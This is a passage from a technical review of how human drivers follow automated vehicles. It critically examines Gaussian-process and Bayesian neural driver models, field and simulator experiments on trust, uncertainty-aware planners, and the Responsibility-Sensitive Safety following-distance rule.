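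Some of the persistence may come from sensor and modelling errors, which *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) notes also accumulate over time. Zhang and colleagues assume that measurement error is independent between time steps and attribute the correlated part to driver behaviour, because a fit could not otherwise tell the two apart. But smoothing a recorded track spreads each position error over the neighbouring frames, which can look the same as a driver holding a deviation for half a second.

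## Experiments with people driving behind automated vehicles

In an experiment, the researcher decides in advance how the leader will move. The leader therefore does not brake in reaction to a distracted driver behind it or a red light that both drivers can see, which makes it much easier to attribute the follower's response to the leader. The leader can also repeat the same motion in front of different people. Recorded traffic has neither advantage. For example, *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* uses time headways (how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current position) from NGSIM and from recordings by Lyft's automated cars. The two datasets come from different places and decades, and either difference may affect how closely people follow.

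### The Waterloo driver model

In *Enhancing Safety in Mixed Traffic*, Wang, Pant and colleagues (2024) at the University of Waterloo in Canada built a driver model from two experiments. In the first, three people in a driving simulator followed a pair of automated cars for three minutes at a time while solving algebra problems as a distraction. The front car held 20 m/s for 30 s, varied its speed between 25 and 10 m/s in waves of changing frequency for 60 s, and then held 10 m/s. The waves help reveal a reaction delay, because a driver who reacts late can keep up with slow changes of speed but falls behind on quick ones. Wang and colleagues averaged the data and fitted a formula from control engineering with a gain, a smoothing lag and a fixed reaction delay.

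In the second experiment, six drivers from the researchers' laboratory each followed an automated Lincoln twice along about 850 m of test track. The Lincoln in turn followed a simulated car through an imitation traffic jam. A GP then learned the difference between the drivers' measured speeds and the speeds that the simulator formula predicted. The combined model is

$$\tilde v_k=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(b_i\,u_{k-i}-c_i\,v_{k-i}\right)}_{\text{delayed response}}+\underbrace{g(v_{k-1},u_{k-1})}_{\text{GP correction}}$$

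where $v$ is the follower's speed, $u$ the leader's speed, $\tilde v_k$ the corrected prediction, and $b_i$ and $c_i$ are eight fixed weights. The weight on the leader's latest speed is only 0.0063, so a sudden change by the leader has almost no effect at first and the response builds up over later steps. The GP might learn, for instance, that drivers doing 10 m/s behind a leader at 8 m/s are typically 0.5 m/s slower than the formula predicts.

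Wang and colleagues trained the GP on one run from each driver and tested it on two of the remaining runs. The average speed error fell by about 36%, from 1.076 to 0.685 (presumably in m/s), with similar improvements on both runs.

It is hard to tell what the GP corrected. The formula came from people driving on a screen at 10 to 25 m/s while distracted by algebra, whereas the track drivers drove a real car without that distraction. Refitting the eight weights to the track data might have removed much of the error without a GP, but the paper reports no such comparison. Both test runs came from drivers whose other run was in the training data, so the result does not show how well the model predicts new drivers.

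Averaging the simulator data can also misrepresent how individual drivers respond. If one driver starts to slow after 1 s and another after 2 s, their average speed starts to fall after 1 s at half the first driver's rate, a response neither driver made.

For planning, the model's biggest limitation is that its inputs do not include the distance between the follower and the leader. If both cars are driving at 20 m/s, the model makes the same forecast for a follower 10 m behind as for one 100 m behind. That may be tolerable in a traffic jam on a short track, where distances stay within a narrow range, but it prevents the model from representing most of the behavior the IDM describes.

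### How it differs from a BNN policy

The BRNN takes the vehicle's motion as known and learns the driver's behaviour entirely from data. The Waterloo model also assumes a form for the driver's behaviour and uses a GP to learn only a correction to it, which helps when data are scarce. Far from the training data, the GP's mean correction returns to zero and its variance grows, so the forecast reverts to the assumed delayed response, whereas a BNN has no comparable formula to revert to.

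However, the correction is less expressive than a BNN policy. Like that of any plain GP, its forecast has only one peak, and it has no equivalent of the BRNN's fixed draw for each rollout.

The width of that bell curve needs care as well. Wang and colleagues want it to allow for the uncertainty of human driving, but the variance they publish is the GP's uncertainty about the average correction. Suppose that uncertainty starts with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, that individual drivers vary around the average by 0.5 m/s, and that the training data contain 100 independent observations at one pair of speeds. The variance becomes

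$$\left(\frac{1}{1^2}+\frac{100}{0.5^2}\right)^{-1}\approx 0.0025,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The next driver will still vary by 0.5 m/s, ten times as much. The published variance therefore measures model uncertainty and leaves out driver variability.

*A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (Wang and Zhang, 2024), by the same lead author, adds a separate noise term that could supply the missing part. It also explains a difficulty with longer forecasts. The predicted speed is uncertain after the first step, and when it becomes the GP's next input, the output is generally no longer a bell curve. Most methods keep only the output's mean and variance and treat it as a bell curve anyway. The BRNN avoids this approximation by running many sampled rollouts, which takes more computation.

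### GPs and BNNs in a steering task

*Uncertainty-Aware Modeling of Learned Human Driver Steering Behaviors on High-Difficulty Maneuvers* (Fieldhouse and Cole, 2025) compares GPs and BNNs directly, though it concerns steering and involves no lead vehicle. It simulates drivers in the elk test, a sudden swerve around an obstacle and back. People who repeat the test get better at it, probably because they learn how the car responds. The simulated driver has an internal model of the car, either a GP or a BNN, that improves with experience. It chooses its steering by model predictive control, which optimises a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and optimises again.

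The networks in this study therefore represent a driver's knowledge of the car, unlike the BRNN, which represents a driver's actions. The simulated driver steered cautiously under a strong penalty on uncertain outcomes and adventurously, like one of the human participants, under a weak one.

With small datasets, the GP predicted better than the BNN and produced control that matched how people behaved over repeated attempts. Its variance also grows reliably away from the data. The BNN can become very accurate with large datasets, but Fieldhouse and Cole warn that its extrapolation is unpredictable and its variance is not guaranteed to be sensible in unfamiliar situations, which is a drawback for a planner.

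The required computation grows as follows, where $N$ is the number of training points, $M$ is the number of summary points in a sparse GP (an approximation that condenses the training data), and $P$ is the number of network parameters.

| | Training | Mean of one prediction | Variance of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GP | $N^3$ | $N$ | $N^2$ |
| Sparse GP | $NM^2$ | $M$ | $M^2$ |
| BNN | $NP$ | $P$ | $P$ |

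With 10,000 training points, a full GP needs on the order of 100 million operations to compute one variance. A BNN with the BRNN's 6,800 weights needs about 6.8 million if it averages over 1,000 sampled networks. A sparse GP with 20 summary points needs about 400. The Waterloo model uses such a sparse GP, which cut the time per prediction from 3.7 to 0.21 milliseconds.

A GP was therefore a sensible choice for a dozen short runs on a track, and a BNN is easier to justify for large collections of highway recordings. However, the accuracy results may not apply to human drivers, because a car responds to its steering wheel far more consistently than a driver responds to another driver.

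### Do people follow automated cars differently?

An automated lead vehicle can differ from a human-driven one in how it moves and in what the following driver believes about it. Experiments that vary the vehicle's movement have produced different results from those that vary the driver's beliefs.

The nine drivers in a test at Texas A&M University did not know what kind of car they were following. In every run, the car ahead of them was the second of three. It reproduced either the speeds of a human driver, taken from NGSIM, or the smoother speeds that an automated controller would have chosen in the same traffic. *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Zhang and Talebpour, 2024) fitted the IDM to each run. The preferred time gap was nearly the same in both cases, 1.52 s behind the human profile and 1.53 s behind the automated one. Random noise added to the IDM's acceleration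 had a standard deviation of 0.381 m/s² behind the human profile and 0.109 m/s² behind the automated one. That difference is about four times the typical spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Zhang and Talebpour conclude that drivers behave less randomly behind an automated car, but another possible explanation is that the IDM has no reaction time. If a driver copies the leader's acceleration one second late, the delay appears as randomness in the model. The model's error equals the change in the leader's acceleration over that second, so it is 0.4 m/s² when the acceleration changes by 0.4 m/s² each second and only 0.1 m/s² when it changes by 0.1 m/s². A smoother leader would therefore reduce the noise even if the driver had not changed. Consistent with this, Lu (2023) found in naturalistic driving data that automated leaders steady the cars behind them mainly by varying their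 own speed less.

The noise values are also doubtful. Zhang and Talebpour chose the values that minimised the speed error of ten simulated runs. Minimising this kind of error tends to give too little noise, as Zhou and colleagues showed for squared errors.

*Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger difference in a simulator. Twenty-four people followed a leader with an automated profile through eight stop signs, and another 24 followed a leader that replayed the speeds of four experienced drivers. The average gap was 24.6 m behind the automated profile and 46.1 m behind the human one. This difference is probably due more to how the leaders drove than to how the followers did. The automated leader always pulled away at 0.5 m/s², while the human profiles reached 2 to 3 m/s² at times and could leave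 a follower behind.

Sharma and colleagues also report that participants' braking differed significantly from the automated leader's (p = 0.04) but not from the human-modelled leader's. This test compares followers with their leader, not the two groups of followers with each other. When they repeated the test separately for each automated braking profile, they found no significant differences.

The effect of drivers' beliefs about the leader seems less uniform. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) had ten people make 14 runs each, at up to 60 km/h, behind a car driven by either a person or a computer. When the automated car looked like any other, they found no significant difference between following it and following the human-driven car. When drivers could recognise it, some kept shorter headways, which the researchers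 attribute to trust in the technology, some kept longer ones, which they attribute to distrust, and the rest did not change their behaviour.

In a Dutch study, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) varied only whether the car ahead looked automated. The same professional drove the same Toyota in every run, but in some runs it carried a fake lidar sensor and a "self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel. Of 18 drivers, about half followed the car more closely when it looked automated and about half less closely, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.722).

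| Experiment | Drivers | What the researchers changed | Result behind the "automated" leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas track | 9 | Speed profile | Same time gap, less acceleration noise |
| Texas simulator | 48 | Speed profile | Average gap of 24.6 m instead of 46.1 m |
| Chinese field test, unmarked car | 10 | Who or what drove | No significant difference |
| Chinese field test, recognisable car | 10 | Who or what drove, and appearance | Some closer, some further back, some unchanged |
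| Dutch road | 18 | Appearance | No significant difference in headway |

The Dutch result is consistent with the Chinese one if believers and sceptics cancel out in the average. It is also consistent with there being no effect, since chance would put about half the drivers on each side. The three Chinese groups are not firm evidence of three kinds of driver, because Zhao and colleagues' clustering method divides any ten people into as many groups as the researcher chooses.

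The Dutch test could easily have missed a small effect. Each car had a GPS receiver accurate to about 4 m, so the error in the distance between the cars could be nearly 6 m, or about 0.4 s at the speeds driven. Soni and colleagues also list two earlier field studies with nine American drivers that reported slightly shorter headways behind automated cars. Both used the data that Zhang and Talebpour analysed, so all three papers are based on one experiment.

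Two recent simulator studies differ on how closely people follow automated vehicles. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) found shorter time headways and smaller standstill gaps behind automated vehicles, according to Chen and colleagues' summary. Chen and colleagues studied automated trucks. As the share of trucks among newly generated vehicles rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps below 1.5 s fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers spent more time behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps, and not because they became more cautious behind any one type of vehicle. Since the comparison was between automated trucks and cars, size may explain the longer gaps as well as automation does.

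### What this means for a policy trained on human leaders

A policy such as the BRNN's takes gaps and speeds as inputs, but not whether the leader is automated. The Chinese result suggests such a policy should carry over reasonably well to ordinary following if the automated car is unmarked and drives much like a person.

Behind a smoother leader, the model's forecasts may be too wide. If we take the Texas noise values at face value, draw fresh noise every 0.1 s, and ignore the driver's corrections, the spread in the follower's speed after 6 s would be 0.30 m/s for the human profile and 0.08 m/s for the automated one. A planner should not use the smaller value everywhere. If drivers look predictable only because the leader gives them little to react to, they will stop looking predictable as soon as it brakes hard.

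A different problem is that drivers may change how closely they follow when they recognise a car as automated. In the earlier hard-braking example, where the time gap was 1.25 s, a believer who follows 0.2 s closer would raise the share of collisions from about 20% to 43%, and a sceptic who stays 0.2 s further back would lower it to about 7%. These effects are large, even though the Dutch equipment could barely detect a 0.2 s change. But the automated car can measure the gap, so the policy would account for at least this part of the change in behaviour.

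The policy would fail if drivers at the same gap responded differently behind an automated car than behind a human driver. Someone who tailgates a human driver may be in a hurry and watching closely, while someone who tailgates an automated car may be relaxed, trusting it not to brake without reason, and slower to respond when it does. A policy trained on people following human drivers would treat the two alike. None of the field experiments measured how quickly people react to sudden hard braking by a car they believe to be automated, which is the measurement a planner most needs.

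Trust also changes with experience. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, distinguishes between trust that comes from personality, from the situation and from learning, and predicts that drivers will adjust gradually as automated cars become more common. The Dutch test showed some sign of this. After reading a statement that the car drove very safely, participants rated their trust at 8.4 instead of 7.9. When they overtook the car, they pulled back in 1.3 s ahead of it, compared with 1.7 s before they had received any information. A negative statement had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see a person in the driving seat.

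Soni and colleagues suggest that people take advantage of an automated car when it is behind them and responsible for keeping its distance, but not when they are following it and have that responsibility themselves. If so, drivers following an automated car are less of a concern. Still, a model fitted to how people follow today may need new data once they have had years of experience with automated cars.

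### Few drivers, low speeds and no real danger

Small samples often miss rare behaviour. If one driver in 20 responds dangerously slowly, a random group of nine has a 63% chance of including no such driver, and a group of six has a 74% chance. The groups were also not random samples. All six track drivers at Waterloo worked in the researchers' laboratory, and three already knew how automated cars behave. The 18 Dutch drivers were all men, and 12 of them worked in science, technology or engineering.

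The Chinese and Dutch tests used speeds of about 60 km/h or less, and the Texas simulator had a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). Braking at 6 m/s² in front of an unsuspecting volunteer at motorway speed would be unethical, so the field tests lack the events that matter most for planning.

Simulators can stage such events, but the consequences are not real. In the Texas simulator, the recorded gap fell as low as −6.8 m, which suggests that at least one participant drove into the leader. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found simulator drivers chose much the same headways as on the road. They also cite work that found simulator drivers braked less, responded more slowly and were less sensitive to closing speed than drivers in real traffic. Chen and colleagues' participants wore virtual-reality headsets, which typically make distances look about three-quarters of their modelled length, so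 a 40 m gap may look like 30 m.

How people drive in routine following also poorly predicts how they drive in emergencies. Chen and colleagues describe a simulator study that fitted four car-following models to each driver, then tested the models in an emergency-braking scenario that briefly shocked the drivers. All four underestimated how hard people braked.

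## Simulated planners that use the forecast

An automated leader can test each candidate plan on many sampled rollouts and choose the one with the best average score. Or it can choose the best plan that meets a chance constraint, such as keeping the gap above 10 m with a probability of at least 95%. Tang and colleagues intended the BRNN's forecasts for sample-based planners, but they tested the forecasts without running a planner. The evidence on planning comes from simulations with other driver models.

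### Scoring plans on sampled rollouts

In the earlier braking example, with both cars at 20 m/s and 25 m apart, a planner might compare four ways for the leader to stop.

| Leader's braking | Road the leader needs | Longest safe reaction time | Followers who collide | Collisions expected in 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 1.25 s | 20% | 10 |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 1.58 s | 2.6% | 1.3 |
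| 4.5 m/s² | 44 m | 1.81 s | 0.36% | 0.2 |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 2.08 s | 0.015% | 0.008 |

With 42 m of clear road, the leader must brake at about 4.8 m/s² or harder to stop in time. Braking at 4.8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² cuts the share of followers who collide from 20% to about 1%, but a planner that ignores the follower would favor the gentler stop only for comfort.

Small samples can miss a plan's collision risk, as the last column shows. A set of 50 rollouts of the 5 m/s² plan contains no collisions 27% of the time. The plans at 4.5 and 4 m/s² usually look equally safe, although one is more than 20 times as risky as the other. A score that rises as the gap shrinks makes better use of the samples than a count of collisions.

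Testing every plan on the same sampled drivers also makes comparisons between plans more precise. Suppose 5% of drivers collide under one plan and 4% under a slightly gentler one. With 1,000 separately drawn drivers for each plan, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 percentage points, almost as large as the difference. With the same 1,000 drivers for both plans, the standard error falls to 0.3 points if everyone who collides under the gentler plan also collides under the other. The BRNN makes this easy because the program can reuse each draw of the weights and $z$.

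In *Planning for Autonomous Driving via Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Action Policies*, Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022) built a planner of this kind for highway driving and lane changes. Their driver model is a recurrent network, trained on about six hours of NGSIM recordings, that outputs a Gaussian mixture over each driver's acceleration and sideways speed. The network also generates 100 plans for the automated car, so the candidates already resemble human driving. The planner scores each plan against 50 sampled futures of the surrounding drivers, carries out the first 0.3 s of the best plan, and then replans.

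The score is higher for plans that a human driver would be likely to choose, and it subtracts penalties for discomfort and for coming too close to other cars. The discomfort penalty is the square of the acceleration plus the square of the sideways speed. Another car within 3 m lengthways and 1 m sideways adds a penalty of 700 × (3.5 − distance in metres). A car 2 m directly ahead adds 1,050, while braking at 6 m/s² adds 36. If only one of the 50 sampled futures contains that near miss, its average penalty across all 50 is 21. On these two terms alone, the planner would choose a 2% risk of the near miss over braking that hard for the same length of time. Any planner that averages penalties makes a trade-off like this between comfort and danger, and Arbabi and colleagues concede that designing the objective is difficult.

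Arbabi and colleagues ran the planner in 600 scenarios from the recordings and saw no collisions, with a closest approach of 1.53 m. The true collision rate could still be as high as 0.5%. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, so none of them could respond badly to the automated car. They chose between versions of the driver model by RWSE, the score that rewards narrow forecasts, and left model uncertainty to future work.

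Each planning cycle took 465 ms on a budget graphics card, too slow for a planner that acts every 300 ms, though faster hardware could solve that. A BRNN with the same numbers of plans and samples would need 150,000 network evaluations for a 6 s horizon, or about a billion multiplications, which a modern graphics chip can easily handle. Mustafa and colleagues' 2026 planner also samples several reactions to each plan.

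### A chance constraint on the gap

MPC searches for a good sequence of actions by adjusting it gradually, and a count of sampled collisions gives little guidance on how to adjust it. But if the follower's predicted position follows a bell curve, a probability requirement can be written as a simple inequality. Wang and colleagues used this simplification in a controller built on their Waterloo driver model, which adds a GP correction to the delayed-response formula.

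Let $p_L$ be the leader's planned position at some future moment. The follower's position at that moment has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The leader wants a gap of at least $\Delta$ with probability $P$. The probability of having that gap is

$$\Pr(p_L-p_F\ge\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{p_L-\mu-\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $p_F$ is the follower's position and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below $x$. Requiring this to be at least $P$ and rearranging gives

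$$p_L-\mu\;\ge\;\Delta+\Phi^{-1}(P)\,\sigma$$

The expected gap must exceed the minimum by a margin that grows with the spread of the forecast. When $P$ is 95%, $\Phi^{-1}(P)$ is 1.645, so a position uncertainty of 0.5 m adds 0.82 m. When $P$ is 99.9%, the same uncertainty adds 1.55 m.

The formula takes little compute, but it assumes that positions follow a bell curve. Suppose that 80% of followers have reacted by a certain moment, and the other 20% have not and are 3 m further forward. Within each group, positions have a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A single bell curve with the same overall mean and variance has a standard deviation of 1.24 m. If a planner used that curve to set a margin for a 5% chance of the gap falling below the minimum, the true chance would be about 18%, because the margin ends just short of where most of the late drivers are. Sampled rollouts would show the late drivers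 as a separate group.

The 95% also applies to each future moment separately, so the probability of falling below the minimum at some point in the horizon can be higher than 5%. Falling below the minimum is not itself a collision, because Wang and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 10 m.

*Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) combines chance-constrained MPC with a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when their outcomes are partly random.

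### What the leader can control

Most uses of MPC with a minimum gap concern a car that follows another vehicle and brakes when the gap is too small. An automated leader cannot brake the car behind it, so it can only adjust the gap by changing its own position $p_L$, either by braking earlier or more gently or by speeding up.

When there is room ahead, adding a small margin requires only slightly gentler braking. In the example, a leader that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 33.3 m, and braking at 5.86 m/s² lets it stop 0.82 m further on. If something blocks the road at 33.3 m, no plan can both keep the margin and avoid the obstacle, so the planner needs a rule for which requirement to relax. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that, for nonlinear systems with probabilistic constraints, no adaptive MPC method could guarantee that a feasible plan at one step would leave a feasible plan at the next.

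The minimum-distance constraint can force awkward maneuvers, as Wang and colleagues' own simulation shows. Two automated cars coordinate with each other ahead of the human follower. At the end of the emergency-braking test, the front car briefly accelerates even though the target speed is already zero, which Wang and colleagues explain as necessary to preserve the minimum distances. A car stopping for a pedestrian could not accelerate like this, and a lone automated car has no partner ahead to make room for it.

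Speeding up also works better in the model than it would on many roads. The Waterloo driver model responds to the leader's speed but not to the gap, so a few seconds of extra speed can open a gap that nothing in the model makes the follower close. A real driver who prefers to follow at 8 m will usually catch up again.

### The Waterloo simulations

The controller's main objective is to keep the front car near a target speed, with gentle accelerations and little difference in speed between the automated cars. It accounts for the follower only through the distance constraint. Wang and colleagues compared this controller with an ordinary MPC controller that used the delayed-response formula without the GP correction and required a fixed minimum distance of 10 m.

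In the emergency-braking test, the front car's target speed drops in abrupt steps from 35 m/s to 20, 10, 2 and 0 m/s over two minutes. The second test uses a standard drive cycle, designed for measuring emissions, with smoother changes of speed. The third is a slower braking test, from 10 to 5 m/s, with 0.25 s between control updates instead of 0.1 s.

| Test | Smallest gap, ordinary MPC | Smallest gap, MPC with GP |
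|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 10.07 m | 10.93 m |
| Standard drive cycle | 10.01 m | 10.43 m |
| Low-speed braking | about 11.1 m | 12.12 m |

The GP increased the average computing time per update from 0.192 s to 0.202 s, which Wang and colleagues give as a rise of 4.6%. An earlier version of the controller had needed about 19 s. On the laptop used, both controllers were still too slow to update every 0.1 s, so only the low-speed test ran in real time. With a longer interval between updates, performance deteriorated when the cars were travelling faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h) before an emergency stop.

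The controller saves part of the time by computing the GP's correction and variance along the plan from the previous update, assuming the new plan will be similar. That is usually true, but not when an emergency begins. The previous plan then contains steady driving, so the first emergency plan uses a correction and a margin computed for steady driving. The next update can fix this a fraction of a second later.

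The larger gaps are weak evidence for the driver model. The ordinary controller kept its required minimum gap of 10 m in every test, and the GP controller kept more than 10 m because it was required to add a margin to that minimum. An ordinary controller with its minimum set to 11 m might have done as well. The GP's advantage would have to be that it widens the gap when the driver is hard to predict and narrows it otherwise. The extra distance was larger in emergency braking (0.86 m) than in the drive cycle (0.42 m), but a convincing test would compare the GP's margin with a fixed one of the same average size. The baseline also lacks both the margin and the GP's correction to the predicted speed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

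Wang and colleagues also report better traffic flow, since every vehicle travelled about 10 m further in the emergency test. That is 0.4% of the distance, and part of the gain may come from the leaders pulling away from the follower to keep the larger gap.

A more serious problem is that the simulated human was the controller's own driver model. The GP controller had the right equations for the driver behind it, which no car has on a road. The test therefore doesn't show how the controller handles a driver who reacts later than the model predicts, which is the case the margin is meant for. It also starts at 35 m/s, whereas the formula came from people driving at 10 to 25 m/s. Wang and colleagues found that the simulated follower moved irregularly at several moments and attributed this to limited training data.

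### A margin that assumes errors cancel

To obtain $\sigma$, the Waterloo controller adds up the GP's uncertainty about the follower's speed:

$$\sigma_{k+1}^2=\sigma_k^2+T^2 s_k^2$$

where $T$ is the length of a time step and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the speed error at step $k$. Adding variances in this way treats the errors at different steps as independent. With a constant $s$, the position uncertainty after $n$ steps is $Ts\sqrt{n}$. If one error lasted throughout, it would be $Tsn$.

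The table gives the resulting 95% margins for a speed error of 0.6 m/s.

| Forecast | Errors independent | Error persists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s in steps of 0.1 s | 0.44 m | 1.97 m |
| 2 s in steps of 0.25 s | 0.70 m | 1.97 m |
| 6 s in steps of 0.1 s | 0.76 m | 5.92 m |

If the error persists for 2 s and the planner adds only 0.44 m, the gap stays above the minimum 64% of the time instead of 95%. The first two rows also show that the same driver receives a larger margin when the computer updates less often. The longer time steps in the low-speed test may therefore explain some of its extra distance.

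The right-hand column is the better guide because the Waterloo variance measures the GP's uncertainty about the average correction, and an error in that average almost necessarily persists. If the GP underestimates the speed of a driver doing 10 m/s behind a leader at 8 m/s, it will make nearly the same mistake at the next step, when the speeds have barely changed. The appropriate margin for driver variability would fall somewhere between the columns, since recorded drivers' deviations typically last about a second.

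In a 2026 revision of their tutorial, Wang and Zhang derive a more complete formula that carries the uncertainty in each predicted state into the next prediction, based on how sensitive the basic formula and the GP correction are to their inputs. The Waterloo controller leaves this out and sets the variance of the speed from the basic formula to zero at every step. The fuller formula still adds the GP's own uncertainty afresh at each step, so it does not solve the problem of a persistent mistake. Wang and Zhang caution that a GP in the prediction model does not by itself formally guarantee how the controlled vehicles will behave.

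The simple formula is partly defensible because MPC measures the real gap at every update, so the leader can soon detect a follower drifting forward and adjust its plan. This works in ordinary traffic, but less well when the leader has already braked hard for an obstacle, because it may have no room left to adjust.

BRNN-style rollouts avoid the square-root formula altogether, because each one keeps the same sampled driver throughout.

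### Penalising plans that the model does not know

Margins protect against a wide forecast but not against an optimiser that exploits the model's errors, as one did in Depeweg and colleagues' industrial simulator.

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, showed that using a forecast to plan can go very badly. They trained a neural network on the I-80 recordings that Tang and colleagues used, which contain 5,596 vehicle trajectories. Given a picture of the cars around a vehicle and the vehicle's action, the network predicts the next picture. Henaff and colleagues then used its rollouts to train a second network to drive, penalizing it for getting close to other cars or crossing lane markings.

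To this cost they added a penalty for model uncertainty:

$$\text{total cost}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\big]$$

where $\hat s_{t+i}$ is the predicted situation $i$ steps ahead, $C$ is the driving cost, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty $U$. To compute $U$, the program repeats a prediction with Monte Carlo dropout and adds up the variances of the results. The random input that represents other drivers' choices stays the same across the repetitions. The penalty therefore targets model uncertainty and leaves driver variability alone, following the same division of variance as Depeweg and colleagues.

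A run counted as a success if the car reached the end of the road segment without a collision or leaving the road.

| Driver | Success | Average distance | Predicted driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 0% | 14.9 m | 0.05 |
| Trained with the penalty | 73.5% | 168.8 m | 0.13 |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | 16.2% | 87.3 m | not reported |
| Recorded human drivers | 100% | 209.4 m | not reported |

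Without the penalty, the network learned to drive in a way that the model predicted would be better than the alternative, but it failed every time in the test and did worse than a car that took no action. Its average uncertainty score was 1,081, compared with 0.4 with the penalty, so the score could have served as a warning but was not used in training.

The best version succeeded in 74.8% of runs. Its training sometimes drew the model's random input without information about the real outcome, so the model could not use that input to explain changes caused by the car's own action. Henaff and colleagues found that this made the predictions more responsive to the action. A planner needs this responsiveness because it compares plans by their predicted effects.

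A failure rate of one run in four is far too high for real roads. The other cars followed their recorded paths and did not try to avoid collisions, which probably made the task harder than driving in real traffic. Henaff and colleagues trained a policy in advance, whereas an MPC planner searches for a plan while driving, but both can exploit a model's errors.

A leader that uses a learned follower model should probably include a similar penalty. However, recordings contain little hard braking, so the penalty is highest for the manoeuvre that an emergency requires, and a planner that weights it too heavily might brake too gently to avoid an obstacle. The penalty is also harder to apply with the BRNN, because the spread between its sampled networks mixes model uncertainty with differences between drivers.

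### Braking as the follower expects

Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers*, penalise plans that would surprise the driver behind. Their MPC controller adds a term to the leader's usual cost function for the difference between its planned accelerations and those the follower expects. They estimate what the follower expects either by assuming that the leader will hold its current acceleration or by using a recurrent network that takes in the last 10 s of driving. This approach suits an automated leader because a following driver who expects braking may respond sooner.

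Ozkan and Ma report that, in simulation, the controller produced more predictable plans and a higher level of trust. This result is nearly guaranteed, because they calculate trust from the same measure of predictability that the controller optimises. The printed formula for this measure is presumably missing a subtraction, since it gives identical plans a distance of 0 but nearly identical plans a distance near 1.

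The controller does not use forecast uncertainty. Its simulated follower plans under a constraint that keeps at least a standstill gap to the leader, so, like the IDM, it is of little use for finding plans that lead to rear-end collisions.

### Planning for the worst case

All of these methods depend on a driver model, and its predictions of the rarest behaviour are the hardest to check. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes an alternative called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS sets limits on what each driver may reasonably do and requires a distance that is safe for every behaviour within those limits, without assigning probabilities to those behaviours.

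Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the rule for a car following another in the same lane. The gap must exceed

$$d_{\min}=\max\!\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's longest response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ during that time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ from the start. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

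Hasuo quotes sample values of 0.3 s for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 and 8 m/s² for the two braking rates. At 20 m/s, the required gap is then

$$6.0+0.09+53.0-25.0\approx 34\ \text{m}$$

A response time of 0.3 s suits an automated follower. With a response time of 1 s, which is closer to a human driver's, the gap grows to 56.5 m, or a time gap of 2.8 s. People in the Texas track test preferred a time gap of about 1.5 s, so many ordinary followers would be too close by this standard.

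The rule is appealing because it reduces future safety to a condition the car can check now. If the gap is large enough and the rear car responds as required, the two cars cannot collide, whatever the front car does within its limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for straight-line driving in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It also translates the checked model into Python code while preserving the proof.

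Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that statistics cannot provide comparable assurance. They estimate that an hour of human driving carries about a one in a million chance of a fatal accident, and suggest that society would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

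They reject simulation as a substitute for a reason that also applies to learned driver models. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Developers then change the policy, and with a probability of one in 100 million the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers. The earlier validation doesn't show that the simulated drivers would be confused in the same way. A BRNN trained on drivers following human-driven cars has the same weakness when the car ahead is automated and brakes in a way that people rarely do.

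Worst-case planning also has difficulties, starting with how to set its parameters. In the braking example, only half of all drivers react within 1 s, while about 98% react within 1.6 s. Choosing how slow a driver the rule should allow for is therefore a judgement about probability, even if the formula contains no probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose settling such values in discussion with regulators, which at least makes the choice public.

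Hasuo notes that the rule may also require harsh braking. Such braking is hard on whoever is following the automated car.

For an automated leader, the larger problem is that the rule makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. A fully compliant leader can brake as hard as the rule allows and still be hit by a person following too closely. Hasuo accepts that human drivers may break the rules and that RSS will not eliminate accidents. RSS does not prevent such a crash, but it does identify who was responsible, which matters to a manufacturer and its insurers.

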